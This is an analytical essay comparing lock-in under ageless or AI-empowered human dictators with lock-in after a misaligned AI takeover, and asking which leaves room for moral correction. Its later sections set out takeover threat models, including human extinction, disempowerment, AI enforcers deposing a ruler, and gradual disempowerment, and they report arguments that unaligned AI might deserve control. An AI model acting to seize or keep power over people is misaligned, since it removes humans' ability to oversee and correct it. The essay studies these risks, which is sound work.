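Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the best-known estimate of how ending ageing would affect dictators. He gave it in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (2018), after Robert Wiblin suggested that North Korea's prospects would be much worse if Kim Jong-un could live indefinitely. Wiblin's reason was that a leader's death at least brings a period of turbulence in which things might improve.

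Sandberg replied that he had used databases of political leaders to identify the most authoritarian ones and measure how age affected their chance of losing power. He used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a factor such as age raises or lowers the risk of an event at each moment. He then modelled a world in which these leaders did not age. In the model, they ruled for an average of about sixteen years instead of about twelve.

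Sandberg explained that few dictators die at home in bed and that most fall to the dangerous people around them. Their risk of losing power starts high, drops as they get rid of competitors, and later rises slowly, partly because of ageing. He appears never to have published the analysis, so other researchers cannot check which leaders he included or how uncertain the four-year figure is. But the result fits the historical record, in which insiders removed most of the dictators who lost power by nonconstitutional means.

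Caplan, by contrast, put the chance that an ageless Stalin would still have been ruling Russia in 2018 at 80%, according to Wiblin and Harris. Stalin died in 1953, so this implies a yearly risk of losing power of about 0.3% over 65 years. If the average ageless dictator rules for sixteen years, his yearly risk is about 6%, and his chance of lasting another 65 years is under 2%.

These estimates can both be right, because Stalin was far more secure than the average dictator. Sandberg's average is also a poor guide to the few rulers who matter most. A reply to the online post *Forever Leaders* makes the related point that dictators differ from democratic leaders more in how widely their time in office varies than in its average length. An average gain of four years could mean four extra years for every dictator, or 400 extra years for one in a hundred and nothing for the rest. Sandberg's model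 doesn't predict the second pattern, but past data could hardly reveal it, since no past dictator had the means to stay in power for centuries.

*Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators*, an article on a life-extension website, argues that a rejuvenated dictator is unlikely to rule for 150 years, because the world has slowly become more democratic since the early nineteenth century and treatments able to extend life indefinitely are at least decades away. But 80,000 Hours notes that the world is slightly less democratic now than it was twenty years ago. A rising number of democracies is also weak protection against a single ruler who gains decisive power over other rulers.

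The political scientist Nyrup finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He examines whether this is because medicine keeps dictators alive longer or because they have become better at avoiding removal. If they are older mostly because they are better at avoiding removal, the increase is weak evidence about the effect of longer lives.

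### How a ruler's health affects loyalty

Sandberg treats death and removal by insiders separately, but a ruler's expected death can cause his removal. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, start from the idea that essential supporters stay loyal because they expect future rewards, which a dead leader cannot provide. A new leader may also replace them with people he trusts more.

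In their model, a ruler needs the support of *W* people out of a pool of *S* who could fill that role. If a challenger takes power, each current supporter keeps his place with probability *W*/*S*. An established ruler keeps all his supporters while he lives, so if he survives to the next period with probability *h*, a loyal supporter keeps his place with probability *h* + (1 − *h*)*W*/*S*. Loyalty therefore raises a supporter's chance of keeping his place by *h*(1 − *W*/*S*). If *W*/*S* is 5%, that is 95 percentage points when the ruler is healthy (*h* = 1) and 47.5 when he has only an even chance of surviving.

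Using data on leaders' illnesses, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that supporters are much more likely to overthrow a leader they expect to die soon, especially in autocracies. They cite the Shah of Iran and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, both chronically ill when their supporters let crowds overthrow them. This is compatible with the finding that elites usually stay united after a dictator dies in office, since that finding concerns rulers whose supporters had not already deserted them.

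Ending ageing would therefore remove two dangers to a ruler, death from old age and desertion by supporters who expect him to die soon. Sandberg's estimate may miss some of the desertion, because age is only a rough guide to how ill a leader is. Ending ageing could also make a ruler less secure, because an ambitious deputy who might have waited for an old ruler to die would have to plot against an ageless one or give up his ambition. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and both matter only while the ruler still needs supporters who could abandon him.

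### Why immortality matters most once enforcement is secure

If a ruler has a constant yearly risk *r* of removal and an independent, constant yearly risk *d* of natural death, he can expect to rule for about 1/(*r* + *d*) years. Without natural death, this becomes 1/*r*. In the table, *d* is 2%, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Yearly risk of removal | Expected rule with a 2% yearly risk of death | Expected rule without natural death |
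|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 20 years |
| 1% | 33 years | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 48 years | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 50 years | 10,000 years |

Immortality extends a ruler's expected time in power much more when his risk of removal is low. At a 5% annual risk, it raises expected rule from 14 years to 20, while at a 0.1% risk it raises it from 48 years to 1,000. Even with perfect enforcement, a mortal ruler's lifespan limits his rule to about fifty years.

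Sandberg's figures fit the first row fairly well. An increase from twelve years to sixteen means the total yearly risk falls from about 8% to about 6%, so ageing accounts for roughly two percentage points. His estimate is reasonable for dictators who depend on human generals, but it does not apply to a ruler whose police and army are loyal AI.

The calculation leaves out accidents. If an ageless man still had a 0.05% chance of dying in an accident each year, his expected rule in the third row would fall from 1,000 years to about 670. An emulated ruler with backups in several places could avoid most of that risk. In either case, the ruler's survival matters less to his subjects if he can choose a successor who will govern exactly as he did.

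### Copies of the ruler in every office

In MacAskill's example, Stalin is copied into the Politburo, the police and the army. The copies don't age, and they replace the insiders who might otherwise have removed him. MacAskill thinks such a regime could persist indefinitely if nobody outside interfered.

Whether the copies would get along depends on what Stalin wanted. If he cared mainly about a certain kind of society, his copies would agree about policy and might not mind which of them was in charge. If he wanted to be obeyed, each copy would want obedience for himself. The copies would also remember that Stalin had killed many of his old comrades, and each would have good reason to expect the same from the original.

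Copies of a ruler could predict one another more easily because they share a mind, which could either deter or encourage a coup. A copy considering a coup could assume that the original had already guarded against it. He could also assume that other copies were considering the same coup, and join them without first saying anything risky. Over time, the copies would become less alike. After ten years, the one who ran the police in a distant province would have his own information, subordinates and interests.

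The ruler could limit this by regularly replacing each copy with an early one, as an institution could do with its AI staff. He could also remove the copies' desire to be in charge, but they would then be servants built to his design rather than true copies, and a ruler who could build such servants would have little need to base them on his own mind.

### Successors and citizens designed to agree

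A mortal ruler who could design his heir would avoid the usual problem of succession, in which a named successor becomes a rival. He could choose an heir who shared his aims and had no wish to rule before his death. He could also leave power to AI systems that would carry out his last instructions.

The regime would eventually have no dissidents to repress, because its citizens, most of them probably AI systems, would be designed to approve of it. But the first generation would still include people whom nobody had designed. If the ruler gave them treatments against ageing, they would live on and remember life before the regime. If he kept the treatments scarce, he would have an extremely valuable reward for loyalty. By Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's logic, supporters who needed him for their next dose would have even more to lose from his fall.

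The Soviet government controlled schools, youth organisations and the press for about seventy years, but failed to produce a population, or even an elite, that would defend it in 1991. Children have their own temperaments and learn from parents and friends as well as from the state. AI citizens would be easier to shape, since their makers could choose all their training data and test the results, but the makers would first have to solve alignment. A citizen who sincerely believed in the justice the regime claimed to provide might eventually notice that the regime did not provide it.

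Moral change could slow even without a dictator if a society stopped getting new people whose opinions nobody had chosen. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way, in which case parents who passed on their own moral views perfectly would stop it. Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris that attempts to test Planck's idea had given mixed results, since some scientific revolutions succeed without replacing people. He also saw little sign that northern Europe's aging societies had become rigid. But those societies still get new people whose opinions nobody has chosen, so they do not show what would happen without them.

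*AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility that values could settle without anyone planning it. This might happen if people stopped dying, there were no new technologies left to develop, AI could be easily aligned with any goal, and no set of values gave its holders a competitive advantage. Immortality would contribute by reducing the changes in values that come with each new generation.

### Rulers who edit their own convictions

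A ruler who lives for a very long time might still change his mind. He could perhaps prevent this by editing his own beliefs, like the zealot in MacAskill's example who makes himself certain of his creed. Editing would be easiest for an emulated person, whose beliefs are data that software could alter precisely. MacAskill thinks it might eventually work on biological brains too, through changes to neurons and the chemicals that carry signals between them.

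People who are not fanatics could also begin the process. MacAskill expects that people might face strong social pressure to make themselves unable to accept views their community finds repugnant. Some edits would also remove any later wish to undo them, as when someone chooses both to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep obeying him. A series of small edits could therefore take a person far from where he started, and the edits he happened to make first could decide where he ended up.

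A ruler might do this because he feared that age, comfort or a clever adviser would soften him, or because he wanted to convince his allies that he would never betray their cause. He would, however, lose the ability to correct mistakes, including any in the edit itself. He would also have to trust the technicians, who could secretly give him other convictions, such as complete faith in them. Many rulers would probably prefer to keep their options open. But if a regime depended on one ruler alone, his edit would be enough to lock in its values.

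### Whether a ruler would change over centuries

Without such edits, someone who lived for 500 years might become a very different person, but nobody knows, since nobody has lived to 125. *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span* reports that people who imagine an extremely distant future without ageing feel separated from the person they would be then, but this is not evidence of how they would actually change. Sandberg thinks a human brain may eventually have to forget some things to make room for others, and he notes that people rebuild memories rather than replay them. A very old ruler might therefore remember little of why he had wanted power.

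Some autocrats have changed within an ordinary lifetime. Chiang Ching-kuo ran Taiwan's secret police in the 1950s. As president, he let an illegal opposition party form in 1986 and lifted martial law the following year, at 77. He was also ill and faced pressure from the United States and a growing opposition. A ruler who did not age and had no foreign rivals or effective opponents would face none of these pressures, so Chiang's example does not show that such a ruler would change.

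A ruler who did not die would probably give up power eventually if he stayed open to change, though people might wait many generations for it. Suppose he has a 0.1% chance each year of deciding to hand power back to the public for good. The probability that he does so is about 10% within a century and about 63% within a thousand years.

The calculation changes greatly if he can also make his rule irreversible, by fixing his own convictions or by giving control to an AI system that nobody can redirect. If he has a 0.4% chance each year of doing that, he is four times as likely to lock in his rule as to give it up, and the chance that he ever hands back power falls to 20%. These yearly chances are invented too, but the 20% depends only on the ratio between them. A ruler who noticed himself softening might also hurry to fix his convictions before he changed further.

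## What a takeover by misaligned AI would close off

AI systems that had taken power might or might not soften over time, like a human ruler who lived for centuries. How much room their rule left for improvement would depend on the kind of takeover. The AI systems might kill everyone, leave people alive without any influence, or govern by values that partly match human ones. People who say that a human regime would at least leave room for correction usually have only the worst of these outcomes in mind.

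### If humans die out

If a takeover killed everyone, only the AI systems or some other civilisation could correct a moral error. If MacAskill's guesses for Forethought are taken as a 50% chance that a later species would replace humanity and a 50% chance that aliens would, this part of the universe would have a 25% chance of staying empty. This fits his remark that preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than one would otherwise think, if the replacements were on average as good as us.

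He bases his guess about another species on how much time is left, since the Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. The history of life offers some support. Octopuses and humans both have complex brains, although their last common ancestor was a simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago. But in about four billion years, only one species has built a technological civilisation. We can infer little from a single case about how often this happens, because anyone who asks the question must belong to a species that managed it.

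Hanson and three colleagues argued in a 2021 paper that humans have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe, and that one explanation is that expanding civilisations will soon fill it and leave no room for latecomers. This inference rests on a single date, that of our own appearance, and on uncertain assumptions about which planets can support life. A guess of about 50% seems as reasonable as many others.

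Both guesses assume that human extinction leaves the world empty. If the AI systems that killed humanity continued a civilisation of their own, another species would have little chance to evolve in humanity's place, and any aliens who arrived would find the region occupied. An AI takeover would therefore close off routes to recovery that an asteroid would leave open. Some people conclude that, if aliens worth caring about are likely to exist, an expanding AI with no moral value would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone.

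These routes would reopen if the AI civilisation failed, for example because it could not maintain the factories and power stations that humans had built. AI systems that were able to wipe out humanity but bad at running industry could leave the Earth to whatever evolved next. This correction would be very slow, and no human would benefit from it.

### If humans survive without power

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes three ways that surviving humans could be disempowered. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise would not. In incapacitation, people can no longer get food and shelter, form relationships or build meaningful lives. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops, whether that influence was held by democratic voters or by a lone human dictator.

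A takeover need not cause all of these losses. An AI system could shape the whole future while leaving people to run their villages, argue about ethics and treat one another well. These people could correct their own moral errors but not the AI's. If it were creating billions of digital minds and mistreating them, the villagers might see that this was wrong but be unable to stop it.

Bales argues that AI systems would want to control people mainly to use their labour and to stop them from interfering. Both reasons apply most strongly to systems of moderate ability, because a weak system could not control humans, and a very strong one would gain little from their work and have little to fear from them. Human disempowerment might therefore be temporary, with AI systems eventually leaving people alone. He thinks this is more likely if the systems have narrow goals, such as giving advice on one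 share purchase, than if they want to make as much money as possible for all time.

People would not regain their influence over civilisation if the AI systems left them alone, and even their daily lives might not be safe. AI systems that no longer needed human labour would have one less reason to keep humans alive, and they might have uses for the land and energy that people depend on.

Force may not be the best way for AI systems to get what they want. Bales points out that countries often find trade cheaper and safer than conquest, and that AI systems that attacked people would risk retaliation. If several AI systems were competing, humans could ally with some against others, and systems that cared about people could set up safeguards against those that did not. Alliances with AI systems seem to offer surviving humans their best chance of regaining influence, but mostly in the early years,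 while they still had useful labour, equipment or knowledge. Later, competition between AI systems might not help people. If one system wanted to make only paperclips and another only staples, people would gain nothing from a fair division of the universe between them.

Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, and he considers the case for expecting such systems speculative. Anyone who compares permanent AI rule with permanent human rule is already assuming AI systems with most of that strength, so his doubts matter more for how likely permanent AI rule is than for what it would be like.

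### Whether nearly human values would be worth anything

An AI ruler might have values close to ours, for instance if its makers aligned it in all but one respect. The best-known argument that this would not be good enough is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, holds that a future that did not inherit human morality in detail, including our ways of revising it, would contain almost nothing of worth.

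Yudkowsky imagines minds that have all human values but one. A mind without boredom might replay a single excellent experience forever. A mind that wanted pleasant feelings but did not care whether they corresponded to anything real would feel that it had helped a friend without ever helping one. A mind indifferent to conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he is unsure whether such a mind is possible.

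Yudkowsky also argues that the loss would be permanent. A superintelligent machine that always does whatever produces the most paperclips would change its goal only if the change produced more paperclips, so it would not choose a better goal because its current one was worthless. He argues that people can judge a goal worthless only by standards that exist in human brains. If no one with those standards has power, "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back".

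Another hope is that any successful mind would develop the values that proved useful to humans. Boredom, for example, presumably evolved because it helped our ancestors, so perhaps any machine that wasn't curious would fail. Yudkowsky replies that most goal-seeking machines would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found, with no need to value novelty for its own sake as humans do.

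In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks the nearest thing to a formal case for this argument is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. An AI's values and ours might agree about familiar options, but a very powerful AI would search a far larger set, where the agreement could fail. The option it ranked highest would then be no better by our standards than a randomly chosen arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing.

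Carlsmith notes that the case is incomplete without an explanation of when and why the AI's standards and ours stop agreeing. An imperfect match alone would do little harm. Suppose the AI's scores and ours both followed a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.9 across all possible options. An option six standard deviations above average by the AI's standards would then, on average, be 5.4 above average by ours. The argument holds only if the correlation itself collapses among the extreme options.

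The loss also depends on how the parts of value combine. If a future's worth is the sum of ten equally important things, an AI that neglects one still achieves nine-tenths of what is possible. If the parts multiply, so that happiness counts for nothing without consciousness, neglecting one can reduce the total to zero. Yudkowsky's examples work because they remove an entire part that many people would treat as a multiplier. Carlsmith cites a similar point by the researcher Katja Grace, that these examples involve rather special ways for values to differ slightly.

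Carlsmith mainly worries that the argument also applies to too many humans. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with endlessly repeated bliss or with a happy life in a simulation. If Yudkowsky is right that value is fragile, and reflection would not change these people's minds, a future they ran would be worthless too. Most people also want good things chiefly for themselves and their families, and two complete egoists with unlimited power would create very different worlds. Carlsmith shows that the reasoning could lead someone to trust nobody but themselves, and eventually not even their future selves, since reading a book might change them.

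He does not accept this conclusion and thinks many humans would do far better than paperclips. But he questions the assumption that a ruler's values are close enough to ours because the ruler is human. The assumption may be true, but defending it would require showing that human values stay similar under extreme optimisation while AI values do not. AI values may still be much further from ours, so this doubt does little to make AI rule more attractive.

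### Whether an unaligned AI could be a good successor

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI, one that doesn't share human preferences, would be morally valuable. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later essay on his post, describes such an AI as valuable "by its own and even by our lights". Christiano objected to the common intuition that we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thought this intuition came from comparing AI systems to children, when corporations were an equally accurate comparison. The future might therefore resemble an automated PepsiCo that spread through space and maximised something like profit.

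He nevertheless thought that some unaligned AI systems might be good successors, and gave a deliberately implausible example. Humans could simulate the Earth until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and put them in charge. We could first test whether they were decent, for example by checking whether they would hand control to another civilisation in their position. Nobody would have aligned these beings with us, but many people might prefer their rule to a serious risk of extinction.

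One objection is that we would trust such a civilisation only because we expected its values to resemble ours, in which case it would be aligned in the way that matters. This is partly a dispute about words. The objection does show that an AI could be misaligned, in the sense that nobody intended its goals, and still rule well. But Christiano's beings would have gone through evolution, family life and politics, while the AI systems that companies now build have not, and an AI that seized power would not have been chosen for its good character.

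Matthew Barnett is more optimistic about the systems that people are likely to build. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he first takes a total utilitarian view, which counts wellbeing equally in any species. On this view, an AI's failure to share our preferences is no loss in itself. A conscious machine could get satisfaction from making paperclips, much as a person does from owning a luxury watch.

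Barnett expects advanced AI to be conscious whether or not it is aligned, because consciousness seems to have evolved several times and many theories explain it by information processing that machines could share. He also argues that few humans are total utilitarians and that people mostly create other conscious beings for practical purposes, such as farming animals for meat. A future under human control might therefore not contain much more happiness than one under AI control. He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, alignment work could plausibly be about neutral.

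His claim that unaligned AI would not be very alien is the most relevant to moral correction. Developers train AI on enormous amounts of human writing, so it learns human ideas of fairness, cruelty and love, and these ideas probably influence its preferences. Barnett accepts that an AI could learn the concepts without sharing the preferences. Like a skilled torturer, a system might predict perfectly what people would call cruel and have no wish to avoid it.

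Even if Barnett is right about consciousness, conscious AI workers might suffer. Pain guides behaviour effectively in animals, and AI rulers indifferent to suffering could build workers that felt something similar because it made them efficient. In treating human and AI control as roughly equal, Barnett also assumes that most future minds would exist to produce goods and services. If the rulers instead used much of their wealth to create whatever they valued for its own sake, their values would matter a great deal.

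In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, Barnett says he would be happy to give unaligned AI systems some control of the future, as he would with human children who do not share his exact values. Children usually gain power gradually, among many other people and under laws that others can enforce, and Barnett similarly imagines AI systems joining the existing legal system. This is a reasonable case for sharing power with AI systems, but a takeover would give them all of it at once and leave nobody able to take any back.

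### Why drift should lead anywhere good

The third premise of the argument for human rule is that nothing would end or change the rule of misaligned AI. This is too strong, because such an AI's goals might drift. A defender of human rule could drop the premise and still argue that the changes would probably not help anyone.

Copying errors and accidents don't tend to improve values. Suppose that each change gives the rulers a new set of goals at random, and that one set in a thousand is good by human standards. After a hundred changes, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one set had been good. But the next change would usually end the good period, so over the long run good rulers would be in charge only about 0.1% of the time. If good goals lasted a hundred times longer than others, that share would rise to about 9%. It is hard to say whether they would, because good rulers might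 stay open to persuasion, while ruthless ones could take every precaution against change.

Reflection could do better than chance if it led different minds to the same moral views. Carlsmith explains why Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares doubt that it would. A false belief about the physical world makes an AI's predictions fail, which gives it a reason to revise the belief, but a bad goal gives it no similar reason to change. Many sets of goals are internally consistent, so an AI that made its values consistent could end up with any of them, depending on where it started. If there are no moral truths to discover, Carlsmith says, ethical reflection is "substantially a free for all".

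He then points out that much of this also applies to humans, who each sort out their tangled values differently. Belief in moral truths would not clearly favour either outcome, because a truth that any careful thinker could find would be available to both a dictator and an AI. Either could also recognise it and not care.

An AI trained on human writing would at least have a better starting point than a paperclip maximiser. For example, an AI that confined people for their safety but also wanted to respect them might realise, or be told by surviving humans, that confining people conflicts with respecting them. It could then resolve the conflict in favour of respect or decide that confinement is a kind of respect, and nobody could appeal its decision.

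Competition is a third possible source of change, and it selects for power. In a talk on whether good values can survive among powerful agents, Carlsmith argues that even after people had solved alignment, those values could lose out to "locusts", agents that use up everything they can reach in order to expand. One reader replied that there was perhaps an 80% chance that space would favour defenders, and that ignoring locusts entirely might lose about 20% of the future's value. That estimate is for a world where good values start in a strong position. After a misaligned takeover, the defenders' advantages would protect whatever values the AI rulers already had.

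### If a regime loses control of its enforcers

If a ruler lost control of his AI police, this could be worse for survivors than a takeover by AI systems that began as general assistants. Trainers would have rewarded the police systems for finding dissent and securing obedience, and the systems might keep doing both after the ruler was gone. His subjects would still live under the cameras and robots, but without a human ruler who might tire of repression or bargain with them.

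A takeover by misaligned AI could also remove a tyrant. Enforcement systems that refused a dictator's order to massacre protesters and then deposed him would be misaligned with him. Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. But even if the systems acted for good reasons, they would still have to decide whether to return power to the people, and the people could not force them to do so.

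The ruler's precautions affect which of these happens. To make his AI police reliable, he would try to train out any scruples that might lead them to disobey. If he removed their scruples but failed to make them loyal, they would be the kind of misaligned AI least likely to correct itself.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone taking it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well largely because they need human participation. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also by being needed. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, so companies depend on people as workers and customers.

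If AI did the work more cheaply, firms that kept humans in charge would lose business to firms that did not. People would expect machines to take over more jobs and would invest less in their own skills, which would make them easier to replace. AI companies could then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, weakening the institutions people might use to resist. All of this could happen without any AI system plotting against people. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

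Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, the milder form, people could grow richer through shares or government payments while a growing part of the economy served purposes that had nothing to do with them. Rapid growth could hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, people could not compete with AI for land, energy and raw materials, and might struggle to afford necessities in an apparently wealthy world.

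Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who own AI may not control it, because its work may be too fast, extensive and complicated for anyone to oversee, and some systems might effectively own themselves. They are replying to the objection that obedient machines would leave their owners in charge, a result much like an AI-empowered regime. An owner who approves thousands of decisions he doesn't understand has the legal power to refuse but little actual influence. The same could happen to a dictator who depended on AI advisers, so gradual disempowerment threatens rulers as well as their subjects.

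People would be able to correct mistakes for longer in a gradual takeover than after a sudden one. They would keep their votes, property and courts for some time and could still agree to limit what they handed over to AI. But they would have to act while governments and firms still needed them, when life might seem to be improving. Past systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they relied on humans, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that systems run by AI would not depend on humans in this way.

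### The outcomes side by side

| Outcome | Who survives | Who holds power | Human moral concepts among the powerful | Remaining routes to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-empowered human regime | Probably most people at first | A ruler or small group, through loyal AI | Present, though the rulers may reject or distort them | The rulers' own decisions; rivals and succession, until the rulers have secured themselves against both |
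| Misaligned AI, humans extinct | AI systems and perhaps other species | AI systems | Perhaps known, but not necessarily acted on | The AI's own reflection or drift; rival AI; aliens; a later species if the AI civilisation fails |
| Misaligned AI, humans alive without power | Some or all humans | AI systems | Perhaps known, but not necessarily acted on | Alliances between humans and rival AI, mostly early on; the AI's own reflection or drift |
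| Misaligned AI with partly human values | Probably humans | AI systems | Present, but incomplete or distorted | The AI's reflection on concepts it shares with humans; persuasion by survivors |
| Regime that loses control of its AI enforcers | Probably many of its subjects | The former enforcement systems | Depends on what the ruler's training left intact | A split among the enforcers; foreign powers, if any remain; the enforcers' own decisions |
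| Gradual disempowerment | Humans at first, perhaps not indefinitely | Institutions run mostly by AI, with no single ruler | Present in laws and public debate, with less and less effect | Votes, property and agreements to limit AI, while institutions still need people |

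## Whether human rule leaves room for later moral correction

The fourth premise of the argument for human rule is that a change in a human regime has a fair chance of being a moral improvement. Its defenders can point out that the people running such a regime would at least know what their subjects mean by cruelty and fairness. But a moral correction requires those in power to recognise that something they do is wrong and stop doing it. Regimes also become milder when mildness is easier or safer for them. This helps their subjects just as much at the time, but the rulers have no reason to stay mild if that changes.

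### Five routes to correction

The most direct route to moral correction is for the ruler to change his own mind. Frederick the Great had exchanged letters with Voltaire for years before he became king of Prussia in 1740. Within days of taking the throne he restricted judicial torture to a few crimes, and he later abolished it altogether, though nobody forced him to. He also invaded Austrian Silesia in December 1740, so a ruler who listens to philosophers on one subject may ignore them on another.

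A ruler can also give up power. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan ordered the drafting of a democratic constitution and abdicated in 2006, and the country held its first general election in 2008, although many Bhutanese said they would rather keep royal rule. But under the same king, around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people had fled or been driven out of Bhutan in the early 1990s, and the elected governments have not let most of them return. Handing over power changes who can correct an error, but the new rulers may not want to correct it either.

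When several people share power, they can argue with one another. After Stalin died, his former colleagues released many of his prisoners, and in 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced his crimes to a party congress. Each of these men had lived in danger of arrest under Stalin, so they probably ended the killing as much to protect themselves as out of conscience. They still used force against opponents, and later in 1956 they sent tanks into Hungary to put down an uprising.

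The other two routes to moral correction are successors who drop a policy, as Deng did after Mao, and subjects who persuade or pressure their rulers, as campaigners against slavery did. A ruler with loyal AI could block both, and could replace any colleague who argued with him. Much of the case for human rule therefore depends on what one person with complete power would come to think.

### The hopeful case

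*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers whether people with power would eventually adopt the right moral views and act on them. If they would, even a global dictator could bring about an extremely good future. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this idea, but say a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed it.

Human rulers might later correct their moral mistakes. Much moral disagreement is really disagreement about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. A ruler who persecutes a minority because he believes it is plotting against him might stop if a trustworthy adviser showed him there was no plot. The adviser could also point out where his policies contradict his own principles.

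AI advisers might also be much better at ethics than people are. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Nick Bostrom, who compares great philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs because they can only just do philosophy at all. They expect AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human, and that each person could run billions of simulations of how their views would develop over millions of years of thought.

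Security might make a ruler kinder. The future emperor Augustus and two allies had hundreds of political opponents killed after they took control of Rome in 43 BC. Once he had defeated his last serious rival, he pardoned many former enemies and ruled comparatively mildly for four decades. But Stalin had no credible rival after the Second World War and still had the leaders of the Leningrad party organisation shot in 1950. A ruler's fear does not always match the danger he is in, and some rulers are cruel for reasons other than fear.

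Great wealth might have a similar effect, because people tire of spending on themselves sooner than they tire of helping others. Suppose that each doubling of a ruler's personal spending gives him the same extra satisfaction, while each dollar he gives away adds a tiny fixed amount. Once he spends enough on himself, say a billion dollars a year, giving away the next dollar satisfies him more than spending it. With an income of a trillion dollars a year, he would give away 99.9% of it, even though he cares only slightly about other people.

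MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this argument has some force, but selfish wishes can grow with income too. A ruler might want more galaxies, more shrines to himself, or more happy copies of himself, without ever having enough. They also estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is only weak evidence about rulers a million times richer, but it gives little sign that generosity rises steeply with wealth.

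### What one ruler would want on reflection

A ruler who wanted to do right could have an AI system work out what he would want after long reflection, then carry it out. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In its example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B. On harder questions, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act where their predicted wishes agreed.

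Yudkowsky intended coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for all of humankind. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* also lists a version that extrapolates one person's volition and applies the result to everyone. One of Yudkowsky's examples suggests why this might work. Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred and makes up the excuse that he wants to stop Steve from hurting others. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. An AI system that predicted his growth would find that he would be horrified by the murder, so it would not count the murder as something he really wants.

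The method starts from standards the person already has, including his idea of a better self, so it could correct a tyrant who was ashamed of his hatred but might not correct one who was proud of it. A ruler whose ideal self was more ruthless would get advice on becoming more ruthless, unless further knowledge changed his ideal.

The last of Yudkowsky's conditions is also hard to meet with one person. He warns against predicting who someone would become if they made decisions alone "in a padded cell", because contact with other people is part of what makes people nicer. An AI system could simulate the ruler's conversations with his critics, but someone would have to choose the critics. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents the proposal partly as a matter of fairness, calling it "just about the least jerky thing you can do". Extrapolating only the ruler gives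 up that justification. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it fair for him to own the world, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why anyone else should accept this.

Even if the prediction were accurate, the ruler might not accept it. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could switch the AI off, but he points out that people of the past would have judged our world badly. Most abolitionists in 1800 would have been appalled by interracial marriage, and some might have doubted abolition if they had known it would lead there. A ruler who kept the off switch could veto any moral progress that shocked him. If he gave it up, he would have to trust an AI system's account of his mind that no human could check, and an error might leave the world under misaligned AI.

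### Why agreement might not last

People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think they agree partly because these things are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure matters, and someone who thinks what matters is getting what one wants both want a cure for malaria. But with much more powerful technology, the hedonist might design lives of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the other would consider nearly worthless.

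Social pressure also produces some of today's moral agreement. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of the practice. If conformity explains much of our moral agreement, people would agree less once nobody could pressure them, and a ruler with complete power would be the first person in that position.

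People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who leave the same spot and go ten metres in any direction. The walkers are still close together, but they might be very far apart after a hundred miles. If each person's views wandered at random, the typical distance between two people would grow with the square root of time spent thinking, so ten thousand times as much reflection would put them about a hundred times as far apart. But if strong arguments pull everybody in the same direction, the walkers end up closer together the longer they go on.

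Whether such a pull exists depends partly on whether there are moral truths to find. Even if there are, they might seem so strange that most people would not act on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if there are none, shared human preferences are far too vague to lead everyone to the same answers about which experiences are best, how to weigh happiness against other goods, and which intuitions to give up when two conflict.

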